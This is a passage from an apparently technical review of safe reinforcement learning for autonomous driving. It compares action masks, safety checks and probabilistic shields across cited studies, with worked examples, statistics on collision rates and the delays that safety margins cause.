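The backup manoeuvre determines how many actions the constraint allows. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with a simple simulated vehicle that had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane at about 5 m/s. Replacing a backup manoeuvre derived from equations with a learned one enlarged the set of states from which the vehicle could reach safety, from 0.23 to 0.33 on the paper's measure. The vehicle could then follow its intended path less cautiously, and it did not leave the permitted area in any test run. The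 test included no other traffic, so it is only weak evidence about busy roads.

### Wrong forecasts and undetected cars

A safe stop in traffic is only as reliable as the forecast it is based on. Wang and Althoff classified 29 earlier methods for safe learning in driving by the guarantee each provides. Only four guarantee safety for an unlimited time. All four mask actions and base their forecasts on reachable sets or on physical limits and traffic rules. Other methods fall short because, for example, they use a constant safety gap, forecast constant velocity, or assume that braking is always safe at a junction.

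Even when the forecast is correct, the test can also miss a collision if it compares positions only at separate moments. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 metres long, drive straight at each other at 25 m/s. They move 10 metres relative to each other every 0.2 seconds, but their outlines overlap for only 9 metres of that movement. A test every 0.2 seconds can therefore check just before the outlines meet and again just after they have passed through each other, and find no overlap either time. Wang and Althoff avoid this by predicting the space that each vehicle occupies over whole time intervals.

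Some methods use several models in case one is wrong. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an action mask, tested on cruise control, whose guarantee holds as long as at least one of its models is correct at all times. The designer must still have thought to include the right model.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, shorten the forecast when their prediction model is uncertain, because its errors accumulate with every simulated step. Their measure of uncertainty increases when the ego vehicle and the cars around it drive at different speeds. But a large difference in speed also lengthens the braking distance, so with a shorter forecast the warning could again come too late. To compensate, they subtract an extra distance from every predicted gap. In the example with the stationary obstacle, that distance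 would have to be at least 3.25 metres to make up for the half-second horizon. Once trained, the agent changes or replans any action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. However, the risk estimate comes from the same learned model, so the method does not guarantee a safe stop.

A better forecast does not help with a car that the sensors have missed. Wang and Althoff enlarge the ego vehicle's starting state to allow for measurement errors, but such a margin does not account for a vehicle missing from the data. Even if the sensors detect the car, detecting it half a second late at 10 m/s increases the distance needed to stop from 6.25 to 11.25 metres.

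Krasowski and colleagues' tests excluded this hazard. Their agent knew the exact position and speed of every vehicle, and nothing blocked its view. They also left out recordings in which another vehicle appeared close to the ego vehicle during the first planning cycle, because the check could not yet have taken it into account. This is reasonable for testing the method, but cars do appear suddenly on real roads.

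### Other drivers' mistakes and the ego vehicle's own braking

Wang and Althoff aim for "legal safety", meaning safety as long as other road users obey traffic law. When the system detects a violation, it changes its assumptions. For example, if another driver exceeds the assumed speed limit, the system can raise that limit for its predictions. But it may already have approved an action under the old assumption. If it then finds no safe path, it can only try to make the collision less severe.

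The ego vehicle can also contribute to a rear-end collision by braking suddenly. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that safety mechanisms can themselves cause abrupt braking, although it focuses mainly on discomfort and hardware wear.

Many checks do not count being rear-ended as a failure. Wang and Althoff require the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance from the car behind it in a lane it is moving into, but not from the car already behind it in its own lane, presumably because that driver is responsible for keeping back. Krasowski and colleagues also leave rear-end collisions out of their results, so a check that often makes the vehicle brake could cause more collisions in total while the reported collision rate stays at zero.

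The highway framework of Yan and colleagues takes the following car into account. If the car behind is too close and the car ahead is not, the framework forbids slowing down. If both are too close, it permits only a lane change or, when the other lane is not free, holding the speed. This avoids provoking a rear-end collision, but it can cause a collision with the car ahead. If the car ahead stops while another follows closely and the next lane is full, the ego vehicle has to keep driving towards the stopped car until the gap to the following car grows. Gentle braking might use the space in front and behind better, but the framework has only one action for slowing down.

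### Adding a check learned from driving data

Hand-written tests may not account for unusual behaviour by other drivers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) kept the gap test of Nageshrao and colleagues and added a neural network that predicts how the traffic will develop.

The first agent trained with the hand-written test alone, and the network learned from recordings of its driving to predict a series of future states from past states and actions. A new agent then trained with both the test and the network. If an action fails the gap test immediately, the program replaces it and stores the rejected action with a large penalty, as if it had ended in a crash. If the action passes, the ego vehicle carries it out, and the network predicts the following states. If any of those states fails the gap test,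 this also leads to a large penalty.

The learned part therefore affects what the agent learns but does not block any actions. An action that is safe now but leads to danger two seconds later still goes ahead during training, and the agent only learns to value it less. This gives the agent earlier warning than crashes alone would, but does not guarantee safety.

Baheri and colleagues trained for 3,500 runs on a three-lane highway and then evaluated the agents 3,000 times. The agent with both the hand-written test and the learned network had significantly fewer collisions than the one with only the hand-written test. It still had some collisions, and Baheri and colleagues write that even one is unacceptable in this kind of application. Both agents collided more often when there were more cars. The network had learned from the same simulator that they used for the evaluation, so the improvement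 may be smaller among drivers who behave differently.

### A highway framework with eleven networks

The 2026 framework of Yan and colleagues combines safe distances with two other ideas. One is a *reward machine*, a small set of states that determines the agent's reward. This one has four: keeping the lane safely, keeping the lane but driving too close to the car ahead, changing lane safely and changing lane unsafely. The reward is zero in the unsafe states and otherwise equals the agent's speed divided by the desired speed.

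The other is a group of up to 11 deep Q-networks. The agent has four actions: speed up, hold speed, slow down and change lane. One network chooses among all four, four networks choose among three actions each, and six choose between two. If the safety check rejects the full network's choice, the framework uses a network that lacks the rejected action. If that network's choice is also rejected, the framework uses one that lacks both rejected actions. Each network learns only from the decisions it makes, so it learns to choose well from its own set of actions.

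Yan and colleagues tested the framework in the CARLA simulator on two-lane and multi-lane roads and at motorway entrances and exits. In the adversarial tests, cars in the neighbouring lane could force their way across when the ego vehicle came close. Each could do this at most once per run, with a probability of up to one in nine, depending on its driving style. The table shows the share of test runs without a collision.

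| Driver | Two-lane road, normal | Two-lane road, adversarial | Entrance, adversarial | Exit, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep Q-network | 8.6% | 5.0% | 62.0% | 27.5% |
| Constrained learning with an adjustable penalty | 96.9% | 37.9% | 48.7% | 64.2% |
| Rule-based driver takes over when needed | 89.1% | 78.1% | 85.3% | 75.1% |
| Safety check, actions tested in order of value | 100% | 38.0% | 89.7% | 66.6% |
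| Same check with mapping | 100% | 87.5% | 88.5% | 85.8% |
| Full framework | 100% | 92.9% | 95.4% | 92.7% |

They also compared the framework with ten people in a driving simulator and with their own earlier agent, which had a reward machine but not the group of networks. In tests at different traffic densities, the full framework had the best combination of safety and speed.

The "mapping" in the table adapts the two-lane check to other roads. Part of the mapping counts cars close to a lane marking as being in both lanes. On the adversarial two-lane road, adding the mapping to the ordinary safety check raised the share of collision-free runs from 38.0% to 87.5%. The full framework added only another 5.4 percentage points. The mapping probably helped because counting a car in both lanes lets the check detect it sooner when it forces its way across, though the mapping includes other changes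 too.

Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the framework one at a time. Without the group of networks, only 38.8% of adversarial two-lane runs were free of collisions. This is weak evidence that the networks are essential, because the framework applies its safety check when it selects a network, so removing the networks probably removed the check as well. The 87.5% for an ordinary check with mapping better indicates what is possible without the networks.

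On a multi-lane road, the framework had no collisions in normal traffic but collided in 13.4% of adversarial runs. The paper's conclusion that it stays collision-free in training and deployment therefore holds only for the tests in normal traffic. The framework reportedly also had no collisions in adversarial training on the two-lane road and at the entrance and exit, and it is unclear why it did worse in testing.

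The test conditions are also easier than those on a real motorway. The framework reads vehicle data directly from the simulator, so the tests include no missed detections. The ego vehicle never drives faster than 10 m/s, and the other cars start at 5 to 6 m/s. Braking at its maximum rate of 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 8.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 75 metres from 30 m/s, so a late warning matters far more at motorway speed.

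### What zero collisions can show

If a vehicle has a collision in a fraction p of all runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a collision | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
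| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

A vehicle that crashes in 1.5% of runs still has a one-in-twenty chance of completing 200 runs without a crash. Krasowski and colleagues tested their junction check on three test sets containing roughly 1,450 recordings in total, and the ego vehicle caused no collisions. That result is compatible with an average collision rate of up to about 0.2%. This is well below the rates of their agents without the check, so the tests are large enough to show that the check helps, but not that collisions are as rare as they would need to be on the road.

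The length of a run also matters. Yan and colleagues' multi-lane runs lasted up to 40 seconds at an average of 7.3 m/s, so each covered less than 300 metres. They tested 1,000 such runs, so zero collisions in normal traffic are compatible with a rate of about one collision every 100 kilometres.

A proof can support a much lower collision rate than these tests can, but only where its assumptions hold. More runs in a simulator that meets every assumption would lower the statistical upper limit on that rate, but they would still include no undetected cars or unexpected manoeuvres. In normal multi-lane traffic the limit was 0.3%, but the same method collided in 13.4% of runs when other drivers could force their way into its lane.

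## The cost in waiting, speed and unfinished manoeuvres

A safety check prevents collisions by removing options, some of which would have been harmless. The ego vehicle then waits, slows down or abandons a manoeuvre it could have completed safely.

### Where the loss arises

A check is made before the other road users' actions are known, so it forbids an action if a collision is possible under its assumptions. Usually the other drivers behave normally, and the forbidden action would have been safe. With a reaction time of one second, Pek and colleagues' check rejected most of the lane changes that human drivers had completed.

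Safety margins also add up. An engineer may allow for a sensor error, a slow reaction, full braking by the car ahead and full acceleration by the car behind. If each of these happened independently in 5% of lane changes, all four would coincide in about one lane change in 160,000, but the check leaves room for all four every time. The events are not always independent, since heavy rain can cause several at once, but the vehicle will rarely need all the room the margins reserve.

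Rejecting a gap in light traffic delays the vehicle by a few seconds because a better one soon follows, but in dense traffic a large enough gap may never come, and a vehicle allowed only to wait could be stuck indefinitely. Learned caution can add to the delay. Isele and colleagues' agents sometimes timed out even after the check had permitted a turn.

One way to measure excessive caution is by the share of actions a check allows. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) uses this ratio to compare checks. The ratio is simple, but it counts all actions as equally useful. Suppose an agent at a junction can wait or pull out at one of three accelerations. A check that forbids only the slowest acceleration allows three of the four actions and barely hinders the vehicle. If the four actions are instead three strengths of braking and "go", a check that forbids only "go" also allows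 three of the four, but the vehicle never crosses. Travel times and completed manoeuvres are therefore more informative.

### How many gaps are long enough

The lane change worked out earlier needs a gap of 81.5 metres between two cars in the new lane. Suppose that this lane carries 20 cars per kilometre, each 4.5 metres long. There is one car every 50 metres, so the average gap is 45.5 metres. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones rare, the share of gaps that are at least g metres long is

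e^(−g/45.5)

For 81.5 metres, this gives about 17%, or one gap in six.

This calculation is only an illustration. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) notes that classic traffic theory often assumes that vehicles arrive at random, which makes the times between them exponentially distributed. The calculation applies the same assumption to distances. Real drivers, however, avoid very short gaps and bunch up behind slow vehicles, and the required gap changes with the speeds of the cars on either side.

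Reaction times account for 48 of the 81.5 metres in the required gap. Halving both of them cuts the gap to 57.5 metres and raises the share to about 28%. But an engineer can shorten only the ego vehicle's reaction time, and halving that alone saves 7.5 metres and raises the share to about 20%. Most of the improvement from halving both comes from assuming that the human driver behind reacts in half a second. If that driver needs a full second, the shorter gap is unsafe.

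The table extends the calculation to other traffic densities and to two of the larger gaps from the earlier examples.

| Required gap | 10 cars per km | 20 cars per km | 40 cars per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.5 m (both reaction times halved) | 55% | 28% | 6% |
| 81.5 m (original example) | 43% | 17% | 2% |
| 113.5 m (lane change takes four seconds) | 30% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 245.1 m (RSS, gentle braking by the follower) | 8% | 0.5% | under 0.001% |

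As margins add up, each extra metre removes a fixed fraction of the remaining gaps. Every additional 31.5 metres halves the number of usable gaps at 20 cars per kilometre, and every additional 14 metres does so at 40 cars per kilometre. A margin that hardly matters on an empty road can therefore make a lane change almost impossible in heavy traffic.

The delay grows just as quickly. If the ego vehicle moves past the cars in the new lane at a relative speed of 3 m/s, it meets a gap of at least 81.5 metres about every 100 seconds at 20 cars per kilometre and about every seven minutes at 40. If its own speed is 30 m/s, it travels about 3 kilometres between such gaps at the lower density and 13 at the higher, so it could easily miss its exit.

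Changing speed helps only partly. According to *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates*, a vehicle that joins a motorway early, at low speed, is more likely to find an acceptable gap but disturbs traffic and increases the risk of sudden braking. Merging later and faster causes less disturbance but requires a longer time gap, which is harder to find.

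### Turning left through a crowd

Mokhtari and Wagner used the CARLA simulator to measure the drawbacks of a short-term prediction during a left turn through a crowd of pedestrians. Each run began with 5 to 30 pedestrians, and five more appeared every ten seconds. The pedestrians walked to random destinations at 0.2 to 1.8 m/s. The ego vehicle had 45 seconds to complete the turn and a speed limit of 10 m/s. Its agent could brake fully, slow down, accelerate gently or accelerate fully.

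The sensor data contained random errors, with standard deviations of 1 metre in position, 0.2 m/s in speed and 10 degrees in direction. Some agents had a noise filter, a neural network that estimated each pedestrian's true position and motion from the last three measurements.

The safety check works as follows:

1. A second neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be in half a second.
2. The check assumes that the pedestrian walks there in a straight line at constant speed.
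3. A learned model of the vehicle predicts the ego vehicle's path if it keeps carrying out the proposed action.
4. The check compares these paths every fifteenth of a second. If the vehicle comes within 0.5 metres of a pedestrian, it brakes fully instead.

Mokhtari and Wagner call this masking, but it is an override in the sense used here, with full braking as the fallback action.

They compared the rule-based driver that comes with CARLA with four learning agents: one with only the noise filter, one with only the check, one with both, and one with neither. Each agent trained for 500 runs. All five drivers then completed 200 test runs at the four-way junction used for training and 200 at an unfamiliar three-way junction. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the training junction first, then the one for the unfamiliar junction.

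| Driver | Collisions | Timeouts | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's rule-based driver | 62% / 64% | 0% / 0% | 17.6 s / 18.4 s |
| Learning agent | 6% / 7% | 10% / 12% | 24.6 s / 25.2 s |
| Learning agent with noise filter | 4% / 4% | 8% / 10% | 25.3 s / 25.7 s |
| Learning agent with check | 0% / 0% | 12% / 12% | 30.1 s / 30.7 s |
| Learning agent with both | 0% / 0% | 8% / 9% | 28.1 s / 28.6 s |

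At the training junction, adding only the check eliminated the collisions but made the average crossing 5.6 seconds (23%) longer. Timeouts rose from 10% to 12%, a difference of four runs that could easily be due to chance.

Adding the check to an agent with the noise filter reduced collisions from 4% to 0% and left timeouts at 8%. The average crossing took 2.8 seconds longer, an increase of 11%. This comparison isolates the check better than comparing the complete system with the plain agent, which would also include the filter's benefit. It still doesn't isolate the check's direct interventions, because each agent trained with its own components and may have learned to drive differently. Mokhtari and Wagner report no repeated training, so some of the difference in crossing time could also come from chance in a single training run.

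The noise filter halved the delay from the check, and the pattern was almost the same at the unfamiliar junction. One likely reason is that an agent with poor measurements more often proposes actions the check rejects, and every rejection triggers full braking. Better sensors or filtering might therefore reduce the delay without making the check less strict.

With the filter, the check adds 280 seconds of delay per hundred crossings and prevents four collisions, or about 70 seconds for each collision prevented. This is very little delay, but the crowd was unusually dense and the unchecked agent unusually dangerous. If the unchecked agent collided only once in 10,000 crossings, the same delay per crossing would amount to almost eight hours for each collision prevented.

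#### Why the fastest driver was the most dangerous

CARLA's rule-based driver crossed in 17.6 seconds and never timed out, but it collided in 62% of runs. It decides when to cross mainly from the time to collision, which can miss a pedestrian who is about to turn or step into the vehicle's path, and the pedestrians in these runs moved to random destinations. Mokhtari and Wagner observed that their learning agents slowed down and waited for pedestrians, which the rule-based driver evidently did much less.

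Most of the 10.5-second difference between the rule-based driver and the complete system already exists between the rule-based driver and the plain learning agent. That agent has no check, so the check is not the main cause of the difference. The result also shows that hand-written rules are not necessarily conservative.

The complete system still failed to finish 8% of crossings at one junction and 9% at the other, which Mokhtari and Wagner list as a problem for future work. Its computing time is about 0.1 seconds, which they consider fast enough for real-time use. However, the simulator's step is shorter, at a fifteenth of a second, so a real vehicle would have to decide less often than the simulated one or compute faster.

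### Abandoned lane changes and missed exits

Some tasks have a natural deadline, and a cautious vehicle can fail them without a collision. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (Yin, Kasmi and Farhi, 2026) studies how a connected vehicle joins a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate their speeds. The platoons have a lane to themselves on a simulated two-lane highway. Every half second, the agent either changes into that lane or chooses one of five accelerations.

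Their check permits the lane change only if the time to collision is at least two seconds with both the last vehicle of the target platoon and the first vehicle of the next one. If a manoeuvre fails the check, the vehicle can give up trying to join. The table gives the results at four traffic levels, with 2,000 vehicles per hour in the platoon lane.

| Learning algorithm | Joins completed | Joins abandoned | Collisions |
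|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 91.6–93.7% | 6.1–8.3% | 0.0% |
| Double deep Q-network | 95.5–97.1% | 2.8–4.3% | 0.0% |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 94.4–96.9% | 2.8–5.2% | 0.0–0.1% |

A double deep Q-network is a variant of the deep Q-network that reduces overestimated action values, while proximal policy optimisation learns a probability for each action. Many of the abandoned joins would have ended in collisions. Others would have succeeded, but with less than two seconds to spare. Yin and colleagues describe these as a very small share of the earlier successes. Whether abandoning them is a loss depends on how safe a join with such a small margin is.

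Yin and colleagues also tried penalising a short time to collision instead of blocking the manoeuvre. With the penalty, the agent trained by proximal policy optimisation completed more than 97.5% of joins, slightly more than with the check, and collided in less than 1%. Both kinds of Q-network did worse, completing under 90% in some of the same dense traffic, because they often joined in the wrong place or not at all. A penalty can therefore also make an agent leave manoeuvres unfinished, sometimes more often than a check does.

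Yan and colleagues tested a motorway exit, which is harder because the vehicle has to change into the right lane in time and then leave the motorway. These are their results in normal traffic.

| Driver | Runs without a collision | Exits completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deep Q-network | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| Rule-based driver takes over when needed | 97.8% | 0.1% |
| Safety check, actions tested in order of value | 99.7% | 42.3% |
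| Same check with mapping | 99.4% | 50.2% |
| Full framework | 100% | 80.2% |

When a rule-based driver took over in risky situations, the vehicle was nearly always safe but almost never took its exit. With the ordinary check, it missed more than half of its exits. The full framework completed 80.2% of them while applying the same safe distances as the check with mapping. So at least 30 of the 50 percentage points lost with that check could have been avoided without weakening the safety rules. The remaining difference must come from what the agents learned to do within those rules.

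### When a constrained vehicle is hardly slower, or even faster

Some checks add little delay. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) combines a hand-written check with a limit on the agent's expected safety costs. The check makes the vehicle slow down if a lane change would lead to a collision, or if the vehicle is driving alongside another car and would otherwise reach the end of the merging lane without finding a gap. It therefore prevents some unfinished merges as well as collisions.

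In dense traffic, the constrained agent completed 99.0% of merges in an average of 11.87 seconds, while the same learning algorithm without constraints completed 94.5% in 11.59 seconds. The collision rate was 0.3% with constraints and 1.0% without them. In light traffic, the two agents had almost the same success rate and their times differed by only 0.14 seconds.

The method also changed how the agent learns, so these figures do not measure the effect of the check alone. An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation and no constraints did just as well in dense traffic, completing 99.5% of merges with a collision rate of 0.3%. But it was slower, at 12.36 seconds, and at medium density it collided in 1.8% of runs, compared with 0.5% for the constrained agent.

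Vehicles with a safety filter can be faster than human drivers. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), connected vehicles enter a roundabout whenever a filter certifies that doing so is safe. They are more likely than not to go first if the next vehicle in the roundabout is more than 1.39 seconds away, while human drivers give way if it is less than 3.89 seconds away. The connected vehicles' overall travel time is 14% lower, and they save about 90% of that time before the merge point.

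The 14% comes from a comparison with human drivers, not with the same vehicles without the filter, so it does not measure the filter's own effect. Human drivers wait longer partly because they do not know what others intend and do not want to obstruct vehicles with priority. The connected vehicles enter even when a vehicle in the roundabout has to brake for them. This works if that vehicle cooperates, but it would be risky with a human driver who expects the entering vehicle to yield. The lane-change example shows a similar effect. If nobody needed time to react, the required gap would be only 33.5 metres, and 48% of gaps would be long enough.

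An early intervention can also be gentler than a late one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compared a look-ahead check with a standard automatic emergency brake in simulated scenes with pedestrians. In one illustrated case, the check reacted sooner, so the vehicle braked less and slowed more smoothly. This suggests that a longer forecast can sometimes replace an emergency stop with a minor correction, though a single case does not show how often.

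### Learning more from the same amount of training

A constrained agent may also drive better because more of its training runs last long enough to be useful. Suppose an untrained agent has a 10% chance of crashing at every step, and a crash ends the run. It survives 20 steps only about 12% of the time, so it gets little practice at anything that comes later. If a mask removes the actions that lead to crashes, nearly every run reaches those later steps.

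In Yan and colleagues' motorway exit task, where each method trained for 500,000 steps, the agent with the ordinary check seems to have been both safer and better at the task than the plain deep Q-network. The plain network collided in practically every training run and never learned to take the exit. The agent with the check avoided collisions in 99.6% of its training runs and completed 42.3% of exits in testing.

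The plain network may also be a weak baseline. It completed only 8.6% of two-lane test runs without a collision, while Hoel and colleagues' best networks completed all of theirs collision-free with no safety check. The plain network also had a different reward from Yan and colleagues' own framework. In the merging task, it collided in practically every training run as well, yet it drove 97.3% of test runs without a collision, so crashing during training does not always prevent an agent from learning to drive safely.

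Experiments outside driving support the idea more directly. In the grid worlds of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents have to avoid slipping into lava. Agents with a mask earned high rewards early in training and broke the safety rule only a few times. Agents without one eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept breaking the rule throughout training. These worlds are much simpler than traffic, and the masks use an explicit model of the danger, while a driving agent has only a partial one.

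A collision check prevents only one kind of useless exploration. When Yin and colleagues began training their Q-networks without a check, about 10% of attempts to join a platoon ended in a collision, but more than 70% failed in other ways, mostly because the vehicle changed lane at the wrong time or place. Blocking the collisions would not have prevented most of these failures. A rule about how to do the task, such as not changing lane before the target platoon has passed, might speed up learning more than a safety check.

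Delavari and colleagues review several studies of robots, vehicles and traffic lights in which masks speed up learning. Their own steering mask slowed learning, but it was not designed to prevent collisions.

Whether a constrained agent learns faster also depends on whether training is measured in steps or in computing time. Krasowski and colleagues' lane-change check reduced the number of training steps but made training take 16 times as long. Simple tests on gaps and speeds add very little time to each step, so they are more likely to save training time as well as training steps.

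## Replacing fixed safety margins with an accepted probability of collision

Stacked safety margins can leave a vehicle waiting for a gap that never comes. Bouton and colleagues argue that hard constraints have a more basic problem, which is that when other road users are very unpredictable, every action, even braking, may carry some chance of a collision. A constraint that tolerates no such chance would then rule out every action. They propose that the designer set an acceptable level of risk and let the agent choose among the actions that stay within it.

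Isele and colleagues also gave a probability for their check, but they derived it from a margin they had already chosen. Bouton and colleagues start with the probability and use it to determine how much room the vehicle leaves.

### From a traffic model to a list of allowed actions

The method needs a model of the traffic as a *Markov decision process*, which specifies the probability T(s′|s,a) of each possible next state s′ when the ego vehicle takes action a in state s. Before the agent trains, a program called a *probabilistic model checker* uses these probabilities to calculate P(s,a), the highest possible probability of reaching the goal without a collision if the vehicle takes action a in state s and the safest action at every later step.

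The calculation is called value iteration. P starts at 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, and the program then repeatedly updates every combination of state and action:

P(s,a) ← Σ T(s′|s,a) max P(s′,a′)

The sum covers all next states s′, and the maximum covers the actions a′ available there. Goal states stay at 1 and collision states stay at 0, because the run ends in either. Each round carries the probabilities one step further back from the goal, and the program stops when they no longer change.

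The designer then chooses a threshold λ, and the allowed actions are

A(s) = all actions a with P(s,a) > λ

A deep Q-network then learns behind this mask. If no action passes, the fallback is the one with the highest P(s,a).

In an invented example with two decisions, the ego vehicle is approaching a junction, and another car will yield with probability 0.9. After the second decision, the ego vehicle has either reached its goal or crashed.

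The calculation starts with the second decision. Suppose that the ego vehicle held its speed at first and the other car did not yield. Braking now succeeds with probability 0.98, holding speed with 0.60 and accelerating with 0.40, so the best probability is 0.98. If the other car did yield, success is certain. For the first decision, this gives

P(hold speed) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.998

The table gives the same calculation for all three first actions.

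| First action | Best probability if the other car yields | Best probability if it does not | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.99995 |
| Hold speed | 1 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Accelerate | 1 | 0.85 | 0.985 |

A hard constraint would forbid all three actions because none is safe with probability 1. A threshold of 0.9999 allows only braking, 0.99 also allows holding speed, and 0.98 allows all three actions.

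With a threshold of 0.99 for the probability of avoiding a collision, the agent is allowed to hold its speed, but the other car may then fail to yield. In that state, even the best action has a probability of only 0.98, so no action meets the threshold and the vehicle brakes. An allowed action can therefore lead to a state where the vehicle can no longer meet the threshold. The first calculation already includes this possibility, because a 10% chance of reaching a state with a 2% collision risk adds 0.2% to the total risk.

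### A left turn with one car and one pedestrian

Bouton and colleagues tested the method on a left turn at a junction without signs, with one other car and one pedestrian. The ego vehicle could brake at 4 or 2 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s². The other car followed priority rules and yielded to the pedestrian, with random variations in its acceleration. The pedestrian walked at about 1 m/s, with random variations. If the other car or the pedestrian was absent, it had a 70% chance of appearing at the next step.

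To make the number of states finite, they divided positions into steps of 2 metres and vehicle speeds into steps of 2 m/s, and interpolated between grid points. They suggest a stricter threshold to compensate for the resulting error. The threshold in the study was 0.9999, an accepted risk of one in 10,000.

They compared four drivers in 10,000 simulations. Each cell shows the collision rate and the average number of time steps to the goal.

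| Driver | One pedestrian | One car | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0.00%, 77.1 | 0.00%, 76.3 | 0.00%, 87.3 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 41.8 | 2.18%, 26.6 | 3.62%, 42.1 |
| Unconstrained learning agent | 0.63%, 22.7 | 0.20%, 14.8 | 0.96%, 22.2 |
| Constrained learning agent | 0.00%, 17.2 | 0.00%, 22.4 | 0.00%, 28.5 |

The random driver had no collisions, so the mask alone kept the vehicle safe in these simulations. In the hardest case, learning made the vehicle about three times as fast, and the constrained agent took 28% longer than the unconstrained one but 32% less time than the hand-written driver.

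With only a pedestrian, the constrained agent was even faster than the unconstrained one, probably because it only needed a reward for finishing quickly, while the unconstrained agent's reward also had to discourage collisions. Bouton and colleagues tried collision penalties from 1 to 5 and per-action penalties from 0 to 0.05. A collision penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy that was no slower than the random driver, and with a collision penalty of 5 the vehicle never left its starting position.

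Both agents also trained with the same reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. The constrained agent had no collisions in training and collected as much reward as the unconstrained one, despite having fewer actions to choose from.

Zero collisions in 10,000 runs is compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.03%, three times the accepted risk. Confirming by simulation that the rate is at most 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a collision. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions.

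### How far the guarantee reaches

Bouton and colleagues write that the probabilistic guarantee transfers to the trained policy, but this depends first of all on the traffic model. If real drivers in the two-decision example yield only 40% of the time, holding speed succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.988. The risk is then 1.2%, which is six times the calculated 0.2% and exceeds the accepted 1%, but the mask still allows the action.

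The study's tests could not reveal such an error because the simulated road users followed the same kind of model that produced the probabilities. A deliberately pessimistic model offers some protection, but it also raises the estimated risk of each action and rules out more of them, which moves the caution from the margin into the model. *Towards Responsible AI*, which applies a probability threshold to automated parking among pedestrians, describes how hard it is to build a model that is accurate and still small enough to compute.

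Even with a perfect model, risk can accumulate. P(s,a) assumes that the vehicle takes the safest action at every later step, but the learning agent may take another slightly risky action instead. If each of 28 decisions adds a risk of just under 0.01%, every one passes a threshold of 0.9999, but the total risk is almost 0.28%. The threshold rule does not prevent this, but the simulations rule out a rate that high for the trained agent, so it evidently did not take the maximum allowed risk at every step.

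*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that no check can fully solve this problem without blocking some acceptable behaviour. To adapt the argument to traffic, suppose that a vehicle reaches one of two junctions with equal probability, that crossing fast at either carries a 1% risk, and that the accepted total risk is 0.5%. An agent that would cross fast at only one junction has a total risk of 0.5%, which is within the limit, but an agent that would cross fast at both has a total risk of 1%. At either junction, the check has no information about what the agent would have done at the other. If it allows fast crossings at both, the second agent exceeds the limit. If it forbids them at one, it restricts an agent that would have crossed fast only there and stayed within the limit.

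A check can do better if it tracks how much risk the agent has taken. The same work describes an optimistic version, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that did not occur. It blocks few actions, but the risk can still exceed the limit. The pessimistic version assumes the worst about those situations and always keeps the risk within the limit, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a check that allows only the safest actions. A third version starts with only the safest actions and gradually adds others from recorded behaviour, as long as the total risk stays acceptable. It is safe and allows many more actions, but it can need a large number of recordings.

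A limited look-ahead makes accumulated risk worse. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at every step, then follows its choice for 100 steps. The threshold allowed a 5% risk within the look-ahead. The final policy ended unsafely in 40.1% of runs when the look-ahead was 75 steps or fewer, and in none when it was 100 steps. Bouton and colleagues' calculation has no time limit, so it avoids this particular problem.

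The designer also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. At a rate of one collision per 10,000 left turns, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each make ten such turns a day would have ten collisions a day. A much stricter threshold helps only if the traffic model is accurate about even rarer events.

### More road users than the model can hold

In the case with both a car and a pedestrian, the first study solved the two problems separately rather than calculating a joint probability. It allowed only actions that passed both tests, with hard braking as the fallback. The ego vehicle therefore could not take full advantage of the other car slowing down for the pedestrian.

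The second study, by Bouton and colleagues, calculates the probabilities for the ego vehicle, one car and one pedestrian together, which takes about 23 million states. The first study's grid had 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, which multiply to about the same number. With those grid sizes, adding a second pedestrian would raise the total to 3.4 billion, and adding a second car instead would raise it to 18.6 billion.

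Their answer is *scene decomposition*. At each time step, the program splits the traffic into small scenes, each with one car, one pedestrian and one fixed obstacle. It looks up the safety probability and the action value in every scene and keeps the lowest of each:

P(s,a) = min P(sᵢ,a) and Q(s,a) = min Q(sᵢ,a)

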